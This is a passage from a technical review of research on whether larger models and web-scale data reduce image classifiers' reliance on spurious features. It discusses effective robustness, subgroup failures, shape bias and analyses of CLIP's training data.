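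The learning rate had a larger effect in more powerful networks. In one dataset of coloured handwritten digits, the colour matched the digit in 97.5% of the training images. Changing the learning rate shifted accuracy on images without this correlation by about 4 points for a simple network, 23 for an 18-layer image network and 31 for a 50-layer one. These networks differed in design as well as size, but the result suggests that a badly chosen rate reduces accuracy more in a larger network. Pham and colleagues used the same settings for every size within each series, so their flat results might have been different if they had chosen a rate for each network.

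Barsbey and colleagues think that high learning rates work by making the network overconfident early in training, when it still relies on the shortcut. Suppose there are two classes, exceptions make up 2.5% of the data, and the network follows the shortcut with a score of s. Its loss is ln(1 + e^(−s)) on an ordinary example and ln(1 + e^s) on an exception. At s = 1, the exceptions account for about 10% of the total loss. At s = 5, they account for 95%, and the next updates mostly push the network away from the shortcut. At a low learning rate, confidence grows more slowly, and the network can memorize the exceptions one by one.

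In their experiments, accuracy without the correlation closely followed the largest share of the loss that the exceptions reached during training. The researchers don't consider this a complete explanation, but it shows that two networks of the same size, trained on the same images, can differ greatly in how much they use a shortcut. Published baselines also vary. With the same type of network, ordinary training on Waterbirds gave a worst-group accuracy of 74.9% in the work by Kirichenko and colleagues and 68.8% in the follow-up, so a gain of a few points from a larger network is weak evidence that size helps.

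### From planted shortcuts to web-scale training

Researchers who plant a shortcut in the data can tell what caused a change in a model's label. If the model labels the same bird differently when only the background changes, the background caused the difference.

Experiments of this kind provide weaker evidence about networks trained on hundreds of millions of web images. The memorization account applies to a model that can fit every training example, and a model trained on billions of varied examples may never fit them all. If it can't memorize the exceptions, it is more likely to learn a rule that explains them, which is consistent with Branwen's argument. However, many developers fine-tune a web-trained model on a few thousand images, which recreates the conditions of Waterbirds.

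The planted tasks also have only two classes and one spurious feature, so they can't test the idea that a shortcut becomes useless when a network has to distinguish a thousand categories. They leave out the case where several shortcuts point to the same class, which may be harder. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) compared web-trained models that differed only in size. On average, the larger models scored 0.6 points lower in the worst group on CelebA and 4.2 points lower on a dataset with two planted shortcuts.

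Web data also usually come without group labels, so nobody can balance them as Sagawa and colleagues balanced CelebA. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) describes a method that rebalances Waterbirds without these labels. The method alters each training image in a fixed way, checks whether the trained network changes its answer, and uses the results to rebalance the data. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true groups were known. The method could work on a shortcut that nobody has identified, but on Waterbirds the researchers already knew which groups to check afterwards.

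## Comparisons across hundreds of image models

Experiments with planted shortcuts cover only a few small datasets. Another way to study the effect of scale is to test hundreds of trained models on the same images. In such comparisons, models that score higher on an ordinary test usually score higher on unfamiliar photographs too, though rarely by more than their ordinary scores would predict. When the test targets spurious features directly, the amount of training data predicts success better than model size does.

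### Effective robustness

A more accurate model will usually get more photographs right in a new setting, even if it relies on shortcuts as much as a weaker model does. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed effective robustness as a way to allow for this:

effective robustness = accuracy under shift − β(ordinary accuracy).

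Here β is the typical accuracy under shift of standard models with the same ordinary accuracy. The researchers estimated it by plotting the two accuracies of many standard models against each other and fitting a line. They first converted each accuracy a to log-odds, ln(a / (1 − a)), because the points then lie closer to a straight line.

Suppose a shift multiplies every standard model's odds of a correct answer by 7/12. A model that is right 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1, which fall to 7 to 3, or 70%. A model that is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1, which fall to 5.25 to 1, or 84%. We can compare two new models with this line:

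| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under shift | Predicted accuracy under shift | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 75% | 70% | +5 points |
| B | 90% | 76% | 84% | −8 points |

Model B is slightly more accurate under the shift, but it does much worse than its ordinary accuracy predicts. A shrinking gap can also mislead. In this example, as standard models improve from 80% to 90%, their loss under the shift falls from 10 points to 6, but their effective robustness stays at zero.

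A model can also gain effective robustness and become less useful. Taori and colleagues found that networks trained to resist deliberately manipulated images had an average effective robustness of 6.7 percentage points on one set of video frames, but their accuracy on those frames was about 8.5 percentage points lower than that of similar networks without that training.

Effective robustness is only an indirect measure of reliance on shortcuts. It can't detect a shortcut that works equally well on both sets of photographs, and accuracy can also fall because the new photographs are blurred or show objects from odd angles.

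### Taori and colleagues' survey of 204 models

Taori and colleagues tested 204 models that recognize ImageNet categories, in 213 conditions. They gave most weight to test sets of unaltered photographs, such as ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet. Other researchers had collected new photographs for ImageNetV2 by repeating ImageNet's original procedure, while ObjectNet shows objects in a variety of scenes.

The 78 standard models ranged from the 2012 competition winner to much newer designs. Almost all of them lay on the line for ImageNetV2 and close to it for ObjectNet. Better designs therefore made models more accurate on the new photographs, but by no more than their ordinary accuracy predicted. Most techniques for improving robustness didn't help with these photographs either. The main exceptions were some of the 30 models trained on far more data.

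| Training data | Effective robustness |
|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs in 11,000 categories | +2.1 points |
| 1 billion Instagram images | +1.5 points |
| 300 million images held by Google (EfficientNet-L2) | +1.1 points |
| The same 300 million images (ResNet-101) | −0.2 points |

For EfficientNet-L2, the extra data reduced the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 from an expected 8.6 points to 7.5. People do about equally well on ImageNetV2 and the original test, so most of the gap between networks and people remained. The biggest gain in the table came from the smallest collection, a subset of the full ImageNet's roughly 14 million images, so the amount of data can't fully explain the gains.

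To test the effect of dataset size alone, Taori and colleagues trained networks on random fractions of ImageNet, from a half down to a thirty-second. Training on fewer images or fewer categories lowered accuracy on both the standard and shifted test sets but left effective robustness unchanged. This fits the theoretical results on collecting more data with the same mix. But the experiment couldn't test datasets larger than ImageNet, and the researchers thought a benefit might appear only in those.

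The gains were much larger on ImageNet-R, which shows ImageNet objects as paintings, sculptures and other renditions. Extra training data gave an effective robustness of up to 29.1 points there. ImageNet-R is probably a better test of shortcuts than ImageNetV2, since a marble dog has neither the fur nor the surroundings of a real one. However, the billion Instagram images used to train some of the models may well include paintings and sculptures, so those models may have been trained on more renditions than the standard ones were.

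### How regular the line is

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same pattern in other kinds of images. They evaluated more than 3,000 models and measured how well a straight line fit the results, where an R² of 1 is a perfect fit.

| Training images | Test images under shift | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Small photographs of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10) | A later collection of the same kinds | 0.997 |
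| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Satellite images from 2016 to 2018, worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | New camera locations | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | New camera locations | 0.536 |

Changing a model's size, training it for longer, or training it on anything from 1% to 80% of the CIFAR-10 images only moved it along the line. Even nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an image by finding the most similar training images, followed the same line as deep networks. Learned representations made models more accurate, but on these tests they gave no protection beyond that gain in accuracy.

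This is good evidence for the weak claim about scale, that if a larger model or dataset raises ordinary accuracy, it will also raise accuracy under many kinds of shift. But it is evidence against expecting much more from scale, because accuracy under shift stays below ordinary accuracy.

The pattern did not hold when networks had to find tumours in images of tissue, where ordinary accuracy was almost no guide to accuracy at a new hospital. Among models with 95% ordinary accuracy, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Miller and colleagues attribute the shift in the data largely to differences in how hospitals stain and image tissue.

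### Groups that the averages hide

Some researchers took the regular line to mean that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice. They reasoned that if better models relied more on shortcuts, those models should do worse under a shift, but on average they do better. However, average accuracy can rise even when accuracy falls for one group. Suppose 60% of the new photographs show animals in daylight and 40% at night. If a better model's accuracy is 90% instead of 70% on the daylight photographs, but 50% instead of 60% on the night ones, its average accuracy is 74% instead of 66%.

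Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such groups in standard tests:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of models on the same source, varying their design, pretraining and settings.
2. Record which images from the new source each model gets right.
3. Search for a large set of those images on which the models with the highest ordinary accuracy tend to do worst.
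4. Check the result on models that played no part in the search.

They found such sets in every test, though of very different sizes.

| Task | Share of new examples in the largest set found |
|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital system | 75% |
| Toxic online comments about different groups of people | 50% |
| Tissue images from two new hospitals | 25% and 40% |
| Objects in another photo collection | 30% |
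| Wildlife at a new camera location | 25% |
| Objects in sketches | 6% |

The correlation between models' ordinary accuracy and their accuracy on the new X-rays was 0.86 across all of the roughly 71,000 images, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. Models with better overall performance did worse on patients with an enlarged central chest cavity or conditions of the lining of the lungs. In the wildlife test, the corresponding subset included partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures. The images left out of it looked more like the training data, with bobcats in the middle of the frame in daylight.

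A search through thousands of images for sets on which better models do worse is likely to find some by chance. But the reversal also appeared in models that Salaudeen and colleagues hadn't used in the search, even those with a different type of design. On random sets of images, the correlation stayed strongly positive. It was near zero on the images that models most often got wrong, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the reversal. However, the method doesn't identify the feature that misled the better models, and attempts to describe the sets automatically gave inconsistent results.

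In *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Jarvis quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best model on average "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". That is the extreme case. The percentages in the table come from sets with a correlation of about −0.3, where more accurate models only had some tendency to do worse.

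Zero-shot image-text models didn't show the reversal. Their correlations on the selected image sets ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. Salaudeen and colleagues advise against concluding from this that training on web data removes the problem. The models weren't trained specifically on either source, so both may have been new to them, or their web data may have included the public test images from both.

### One spurious feature and two

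Sarridis and colleagues tested 194 public image-text models on known shortcuts. The models had between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters and were trained on collections of 13 million to 12.8 billion examples. All the models worked zero-shot, so no fine-tuning data could add or remove a shortcut.

The researchers compared accuracy on ImageNet with worst-group accuracy on the blond-hair task in CelebA and on UrbanCars. Other researchers had made UrbanCars by pasting cars onto city or country backgrounds next to a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow. The model has to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as pickups. In the hardest images, the background and the second object both suggest the wrong type.

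Sarridis and colleagues then calculated rank correlations, which are 1 if two rankings of the models agree perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated.

| Property of the model | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Model size predicted accuracy well on ImageNet but not at all on UrbanCars. ImageNet accuracy didn't reliably predict performance on UrbanCars either. Two models with 83.0% and 83.1% accuracy on ImageNet had worst-group accuracies of 31.2% and 86.4% on UrbanCars.

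Larger models usually differ from smaller ones in more than size, so the researchers also picked out 11 series in which the models differed only in size. These gave 26 pairs of a smaller and a larger model. On ImageNet, the larger model scored higher in 25 of the pairs, with an average gain of 2.6 points. The average loss of 4.2 points in the worst group, mentioned earlier, was on UrbanCars.

Despite that average loss, the results are better evidence that size has no predictable effect on UrbanCars scores than that larger models do worse. The larger model did better in 12 pairs, worse in 13 and the same in one. The swings were large. For example, one series scored 72.8%, 48.8%, 70.0% and 78.4% in order of size. The whole loss comes from the nine pairs in SigLIP and SigLIP2, two related families of Google models. In the other 17 pairs, the larger model gained about 1.5 points on average.

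The wording of the written descriptions also matters. When Sarridis and colleagues used 80 different phrasings, the correlation between model size and worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars rose from 0.05 to 0.19. The correlation between the amount of data and worst-group accuracy rose from 0.41 to 0.49, so data remained the better predictor.

Accuracy within the UrbanCars groups suggests why model size helps so little. The correlation between size and accuracy was 0.52 when the background and the second object both matched the car, but only 0.16 when both conflicted with it. The correlation between the amount of data and accuracy was nearly the same in both cases, at 0.53 and 0.54. Sarridis and colleagues think that larger models get better at using context, which helps them only when the context points to the right answer.

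Data quality seemed to matter as well. Models trained on a carefully filtered collection of about 2 billion examples averaged 78.7% in the worst group on UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute this gap to curation alone, but the models also differed in design. A closer comparison is between DataComp and CommonPool, which they describe as filtered and unfiltered selections from the same source. Here filtering evidently helped a great deal with one shortcut and not at all with another. At a billion examples, models trained on either collection averaged 62.0% on UrbanCars, but on CelebA those trained on filtered data averaged 81.1%, against 52.7% for the others.

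### Shape and texture

The most encouraging results for scale concern image networks' tendency to rely on texture rather than shape. To measure this, researchers make images in which the two cues conflict, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. A model's *shape bias* is

shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

People score about 0.96, according to *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026).

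*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 models with 90 people on 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes, noisy pictures and pictures whose shape and texture conflict. Training on more data improved accuracy more than any change of design. Standard networks trained on 14 million to 940 million images did better than a more advanced design trained on about one million. The best models matched or beat people on most of the sets, although the people saw each picture for only a fifth of a second. Several approaches raised shape bias, but none reached the human level.

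These gains look much bigger than the one or two points that Taori and colleagues found on new photographs. The two results are compatible, because most of the 17 sets tested distortions such as noise and blur. In Taori and colleagues' survey, the correlation between effective robustness to such distortions and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was only 0.24. A network can become robust to noise and still rely on grass in the background to recognize cows.

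Researchers at Google later built an image model with 22 billion parameters, when the largest comparable model had 4 billion. In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues (2023) reported that it balanced shape and texture more as people do than any earlier model had. Varied data won't easily make texture useless as a shortcut, so this progress is good evidence for the weak claim.

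Shape bias ignores every answer that matches neither the shape nor the texture, so a model that gives 48 shape answers, 2 texture answers and more than a thousand wrong ones still scores 0.96. Greater shape bias also doesn't guarantee robustness. Geirhos and colleagues found that training networks to resist manipulated images raised their shape bias above that of nearly all other models, but the networks' accuracy fell by 50% when the researchers rotated the pictures by 90 degrees.

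The images are also ambiguous. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) reports how well people agreed about what the standard images show, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture. If people can't tell which texture an image contains, a model's failure to name it is weak evidence of how the model processes images.

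Larger models don't always have a higher shape bias. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) tested models that combine an image network with a language model to answer questions about pictures. Using a larger language model raised or lowered shape bias by a few points, and the largest models overall didn't have the highest shape bias. Much of the extra size in these models is in the language model, so it may have little influence on how they process an image.

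### Distractors that fool CLIP

In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) found another benefit of size. They broke CLIP's description of each image into thousands of components and looked for those that contributed unusually strongly to a wrong match. They then collected images that shared the misleading feature but not the object. They also included 50 spurious features that an earlier study had found in ImageNet.

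The researchers measured how reliably each model scored a real example of a category higher than one of these distractors. Larger versions of CLIP consistently did better. Matching images to text was also more robust against spurious features than training a new classifier on CLIP's image features. However, CLIP did poorly with ambiguous words (a "crane" can be a bird or a machine) and with writing in the picture.

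The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of size. Dreyer and colleagues found their new failure cases by examining one of the smaller models, so the test set contains that model's mistakes and may miss those of the larger ones. The 50 older cases don't have this problem. The largest model was also trained on a different collection of images, but two of the other models, which differ in size, were trained on the same collection as each other.

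### Multimodal models

Multimodal models, which answer questions about images in ordinary language, are much larger than the models in these surveys and train on more varied data. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether these models still use shortcuts. In one example, a model said that a person walking with ski poles was skiing.

The researchers began with 11,225 questions about images that OpenAI's GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o picked out 1,717 errors that a spurious feature might explain, and human reviewers accepted 194. For each of these, the researchers generated ten pictures with the suspected feature and ten without it. They kept 124 questions for which the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three leading models by 30 points or more.

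All 15 models in the study scored below chance on the original 124 questions. The best two got 37.9% right, while random guessing would get 40.7%. The scores are low partly because the researchers chose questions that had a tempting wrong answer and that GPT-4o had got wrong. Models from other companies evidently made many of the same mistakes. On the generated pictures with the spurious feature, the best model scored 51.5%, compared with 82.0% on ordinary questions from the same sources.

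Larger models weren't consistently better:

| Model | Original questions | Generated pictures with the spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 11 billion parameters | 37.9% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2, 90 billion | 31.5% | 38.1% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 33.9% | 42.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 37.9% | 42.4% |

Some of the problem was how the models used visual information. When Yang and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to describe any misleading features before answering, its accuracy on the original questions rose from 16% to 42%. Fine-tuning the smaller Qwen model on generated examples raised its accuracy from 35.2% to 78.4% on types of spurious correlation it hadn't trained on. The fine-tuned model did about 14 points worse on ordinary questions, which suggests that the shortcuts had helped it answer them.

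The models in SpuriVerse date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are much more capable. In *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 36% on tasks with images and its successor Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 67%. That benchmark covers weaknesses in general, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from relying less on spurious features.

More specific tests from 2026 still find shortcuts. *Modality Fault Lines* gave 14 models questions about images and sound but supplied only the text. Every model beat chance by 9 to 23 points. With the images and sound included, the models scored about 45 to 55 points above chance, so clues in the text explain only a minority of their success.

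*Words Speak Louder?* (2026) examined clips in which the spoken words pointed to one answer and the rest of the recording to another. Five systems built on language models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters followed the words in 53% to 65% of these cases, and the rate did not fall steadily as size increased. Without the words, the same systems got 63% to 73% of the cases right. They could use the other evidence but gave it too little weight, much as the Waterbirds networks did with the birds. These models are very small by current standards, so the results are weak evidence about the largest ones.

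### What the comparisons cannot separate

Most of these surveys compare models that different organizations built for their own purposes. An organization that can afford a very large model will usually also train it on more data, with sharper images and newer methods. If such a model relies less on shortcuts, we can't tell from a survey which of these was responsible. The 11 matched series in the study by Sarridis and colleagues come closest to isolating size, but their largest models have only a few billion parameters.

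Effective robustness can be misleading for models trained on web data, because the line comes from models trained on ImageNet. Radford and colleagues reasoned that a model that never trained on ImageNet can't exploit patterns peculiar to it, so a web-trained model may score lower on ImageNet's own test. In the earlier numerical example, a standard model with 80% ordinary accuracy gets 70% under the shift. The line predicts 64% for a web-trained model that gets only 75% on ImageNet. If that model also gets 70% under the shift, its effective robustness is 6 points, even though it is no more accurate on the new photographs than the standard model.

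The surveys also can't separate the effect of the amount of data from the effect of its diversity, because web collections with billions of images draw on more websites, countries and languages than smaller ones do. Google's collection of 10 billion image-text pairs, for example, covers 109 languages. The correlation of 0.41 between the amount of data and worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars could therefore come from the number of images, their diversity or both. To separate the two effects, researchers have to train new models on collections that differ only in size or only in diversity.

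## Experiments that change the training data

CLIP is the strongest evidence for the belief that scale removes shortcuts. In 2021 Radford and colleagues tested it on seven image collections from new sources, including sketches and video frames. A standard ImageNet network made five times as many mistakes on these as on ImageNet's own test. CLIP shrank the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and on the new images by up to 75%, after years in which better training techniques had hardly helped.

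But CLIP differed from earlier networks in several ways at once. Other researchers have since trained models that change one factor at a time, and found that the gain came mostly from which images CLIP trained on and much less from how many there were.

### Five possible causes

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, considered five explanations for CLIP's effective robustness: the number of training images, the mix of images, the captions used in training, the prompts used in testing, and the loss function. They left out model size because Radford and colleagues had already found that it made no difference to the robustness of CLIP models.

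To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues needed images with both captions and ordinary labels. Much of ImageNet came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, so they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of its training images. They trained one network on these images and their text, as OpenAI had trained CLIP, and another on the same images with ImageNet's labels. Under shift, both were about as accurate as the line for ImageNet models predicts. When the researchers used the text half of OpenAI's CLIP in the first network, its accuracy rose but its effective robustness didn't.

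Fang and colleagues also tried the reverse, removing most of the language from YFCC-15M, a dataset that does make CLIP robust. It contains about 15 million Flickr images with English text. They pretrained a network on the images alone, then fine-tuned it on labels they had assigned by searching the captions for the names of ImageNet categories.

| Training on YFCC-15M | Accuracy on ImageNet | Average accuracy under shift |
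|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with full captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| Images alone, then labels from matching words | 35.7% | 18.8% |

The two models had similar effective robustness, and both had more than networks trained on ImageNet. The YFCC networks showed this robustness at 36% to 38% accuracy on ImageNet, so the network trained on ImageNet's captions in the first experiment is unlikely to have lacked it just because its accuracy was low, at about 32%.

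Prompts and the loss function had little effect either. Fang and colleagues tried over a hundred combinations of prompts and category names, some with random words added. A few raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, and mixing in random guesses would have had the same effect. Networks trained on ImageNet with loss functions similar to CLIP's had little or no effective robustness.

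Fang and colleagues concluded that the diversity of the training images was the main cause. Their experiments showed that the source of the images matters but didn't measure diversity separately. YFCC also differs from ImageNet in other ways. For example, people checked that ImageNet's images showed the right object, which nobody did for YFCC. Captions still help indirectly, because they let developers use a huge range of unlabelled images.

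### More images of the same kind

Fang and colleagues relied on earlier work to assess the first candidate, the number of images. Taori, Miller and their colleagues had found that training on a random fraction of a dataset lowers accuracy but does not change effective robustness.

A developer who collects ten times as many images from the same source should therefore expect a more accurate model, even on unfamiliar images. But the model's accuracy will still drop under a distribution shift, by about as much as its ordinary accuracy predicts.

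Taori and colleagues thought size might still help in datasets larger than ImageNet. Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, provide evidence against this. They tested 84 CLIP models on ImageNet pictures that annotators had marked for factors such as pose, texture and background, and compared accuracy on the pictures marked for each factor with overall accuracy. Models trained on 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion images from LAION, a public collection of web images, all followed the same trend between the two accuracies.

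Models trained on OpenAI's own collection were more robust than the LAION models to changes of background and pose, but less robust to unusual shapes. Changing the source of the images therefore altered the pattern of errors, while using 25 times as many images from one source did not.

Models can be robust without training on hundreds of millions of images. In *Interpreting CLIP*, Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) found that CLIP models trained on any of six web collections were robust to the usual ImageNet shifts. The smallest collection has 12 million images. Models trained only on ImageNet, with labels or with captions, typically lost more than half their accuracy on the shifted images.

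Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, came closer to varying diversity alone. They made several datasets of about 450,000 web images each by changing how closely a caption had to match a category. Looser matching let in more varied images, and models trained on these were less biased toward common categories. However, robustness to an uneven number of examples per category may not carry over to unusual backgrounds. This robustness also improved when the researchers added more data.

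### Animals on unusual backgrounds

Most of the tests in which CLIP did so well were designed to expose the weaknesses of ImageNet networks. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built a test for CLIP's own weaknesses, called CounterAnimal:

1. They collected 300 to 800 recent photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a website where people share sightings of wildlife.
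2. They discarded unclear pictures and labelled the background of the rest by hand.
3. They ran one CLIP model on the photographs and kept the animals for which its accuracy changed by more than 5 points with the background.
4. For each animal, the background with the highest accuracy became the easy group and the one with the lowest became the hard group.

The final set has 45 animals and about 13,000 photographs. The CLIP model used in the selection recognized 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% of those on grass. For vultures, its accuracy fell from 87.8% against the sky to 41.8% in trees.

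The table shows results for some of the other models. The last column, calculated from the two accuracies, is a model's odds of a correct answer on the harder background divided by its odds on the easier one. A value of 1 would mean that the background made no difference.

| Model size | Training images | Easy group | Hard group | Drop (points) | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | LAION, 400 million | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 | 0.40 |
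| Base | LAION, 2 billion | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 | 0.42 |
| Base | DataComp, 1 billion, filtered | 80.4% | 64.2% | 16.1 | 0.44 |
| Large | LAION, 400 million | 80.9% | 63.3% | 17.6 | 0.41 |
| Large | LAION, 2 billion | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 | 0.42 |
| Large | DataComp, 1 billion, filtered | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 | 0.48 |
| Largest | LAION, 2 billion | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 | 0.47 |

Training on five times as many LAION images reduced the drop by only one or two points. Larger models and filtered data reduced it much more, and Wang and colleagues concluded that both make CLIP more robust. They suggested that a larger dataset may contain the same biases as a smaller one.

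The gains from size and filtering look less impressive in the last column. From the base model to the largest one trained on the same 2 billion images, the drop nearly halves, but the effect on the odds changes only from 0.42 to 0.47. Most of the improvement is what we'd expect from a model that has become better at recognizing animals in general. Training the large model on DataComp, which is filtered, instead of unfiltered LAION raised its figure from 0.42 to 0.48, but another filtered collection, of 2 billion images, left it at 0.42. Sarridis and colleagues also found mixed results from curation. The larger model and the filtered data are still better choices for identifying polar bears on grass, since both lead to more correct answers on the hard photographs.

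Networks trained on ImageNet lost less accuracy than CLIP between the easy and hard groups. This comparison is unfair to CLIP, because Wang and colleagues used a CLIP model's mistakes to choose the photographs. They did this to find the spurious features that CLIP had learned. A test built from an ImageNet network's mistakes would probably favour CLIP.

The hard photographs may also be difficult for reasons other than the model's reliance on backgrounds. *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly* (2024) notes that many of the animals in them are camouflaged and hard even for people to find, while the easy photographs often show the animal against white. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that reliance on backgrounds can't explain the whole gap. Researchers still use CounterAnimal to measure that reliance, as in *SwordBench* (2026), but backgrounds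 probably explain only part of the drops in the table.

The survey by Tu and colleagues avoids this selection problem because its photographs come from ImageNet's existing test. They compared the CLIP models with 127 others and found CLIP more robust on six of ten factors, including texture and shape, but less robust to changes in pose and to partly hidden objects. On backgrounds, the best-known shortcut, CLIP followed about the same trend as the other models, so its training data seem to have given it no extra protection.

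### A smaller dataset and a different design

A comparison on Waterbirds shows that a model can rely less on backgrounds without training on more images. In *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, Ranasinghe, McKinzie and colleagues (2022) trained a variant called CLIPpy on 12 million image-text pairs. They tested CLIPpy and the comparison model zero-shot, meaning neither had trained on Waterbirds.

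| Group | CLIPpy, 12 million pairs | OpenAI's CLIP, 400 million pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 76.9% | 88.3% |
| Waterbird on land | 74.9% | 70.1% |
| Landbird on land | 84.1% | 99.1% |
| Landbird on water | 80.0% | 90.5% |

When waterbirds were moved from water to land, CLIPpy's accuracy fell 2.0 points and CLIP's fell 18.2. When landbirds were moved from land to water, CLIPpy's fell 4.1 points and CLIP's fell 8.6. But CLIPpy was more accurate than CLIP only for waterbirds on land, and CLIP was more accurate in the other three groups.

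Ranasinghe and colleagues made CLIPpy less sensitive to backgrounds by changing its design, not by using a smaller dataset. They started from networks that others had trained on images alone and on text alone. They also changed how the model summarizes an image. CLIP learns a summary of all the patches in a picture, whereas CLIPpy takes the highest value of each feature found in any patch. The researchers think this encourages the model to link a word such as "bird" to the part of the picture that shows the bird. A standard CLIP model that they trained themselves lost over 32 points for both kinds of bird. The comparison shows that design can matter more than a 33-fold difference in data, but it doesn't show what would happen if CLIPpy were trained on 400 million pairs.

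### Test images that resemble the training data

A sketch test was severe for a network trained almost entirely on photographs, but it may not have been for CLIP, since the web is full of sketches. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found that LAION's 400 million images included near-copies of 3.1% of the images in a standard sketch test, while ImageNet's training images included near-copies of 0.04%. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified 69% of the sketches with near-copies, compared with 35% of the sketches least like anything in its training data.

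To test whether CLIP succeeded because its training images resembled the test images, researchers removed the closest matches from LAION and trained the model again. For each test sketch, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set, then deleted every LAION image that resembled the sketch more closely. This removed 8.3 million of about 200 million images and left LAION no closer to the test set than ImageNet is.

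Removing near-copies of the test images from CLIP's training data lowered its accuracy on sketches from 50.2% to 44.8%. A network trained on ImageNet with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs would be expected to get about 14% on the sketches. Near-copies therefore explained only a small part of CLIP's advantage, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggested that CLIP had learned more general features from the scale and diversity of its data.

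Much of the LAION data added little. A model trained on the 100 million images closest to those in six standard tests did about as well as one trained on the full collection. Selecting images this way requires the test images, so developers couldn't use it to prepare for situations they haven't foreseen. But the result is further evidence that the kind of image matters more than the number.

A year later, much of the same group reached a less favourable conclusion about CLIP in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). The earlier experiment had removed the sketches most like the test images but left many others. For the new study, the researchers labelled thousands of images by hand and trained a classifier to separate natural photographs from renditions, such as sketches, paintings and clip art. They found that at least 6.4% of the earlier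 experiment's reduced dataset, or about 12 million images, were renditions.

They then trained CLIP on 57 million LAION images that the classifier had identified as natural photographs. This model did much worse on renditions than ordinary CLIP. The researchers concluded that training on web data creates only an "illusion" of generalizing to new kinds of image, because the training data already included those kinds.

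When Mayilvahanan and colleagues mixed photographs and renditions in different proportions, effective robustness on each kind of image was between the levels that the two sources produced alone. Nguyen and colleagues had found the same in 2022 when they combined whole web collections. Adding a second source can therefore make a model less robust to a particular shift if the first source suited that shift better. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found a mixture that worked best across both kinds of image, but a developer must decide which kinds matter before looking for such a mixture.

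### Learning the animal or covering more situations

These results could mean that diverse data teaches a model the core features of a category, which it can then recognize anywhere. They could also mean that diverse data just leaves fewer situations that the model hasn't trained on, and that we mistake this broad coverage for general understanding.

Adding photographs of cows on beaches to the training data makes beaches familiar to the model, and also makes a cow's shape a better predictor of the label than grass. Either effect could explain an improvement, and only a test on something absent from the training data can distinguish between them.

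Radford and colleagues ran one such test in 2021, with handwritten digits. CLIP was right 88% of the time, worse than a very simple classifier trained on the raw pixels, and a search found almost no similar images in CLIP's training data. They wrote that CLIP does little about the underlying weakness of deep learning and tries to get around it by making all data familiar. They called the hope that this would work a "naive assumption". The experiment without renditions also supports the coverage reading, as does a result by Shi and colleagues that Crabbé and colleagues report. When Shi and colleagues accounted for accuracy on both YFCC and ImageNet, no model, including CLIP, was significantly more robust than the rest.

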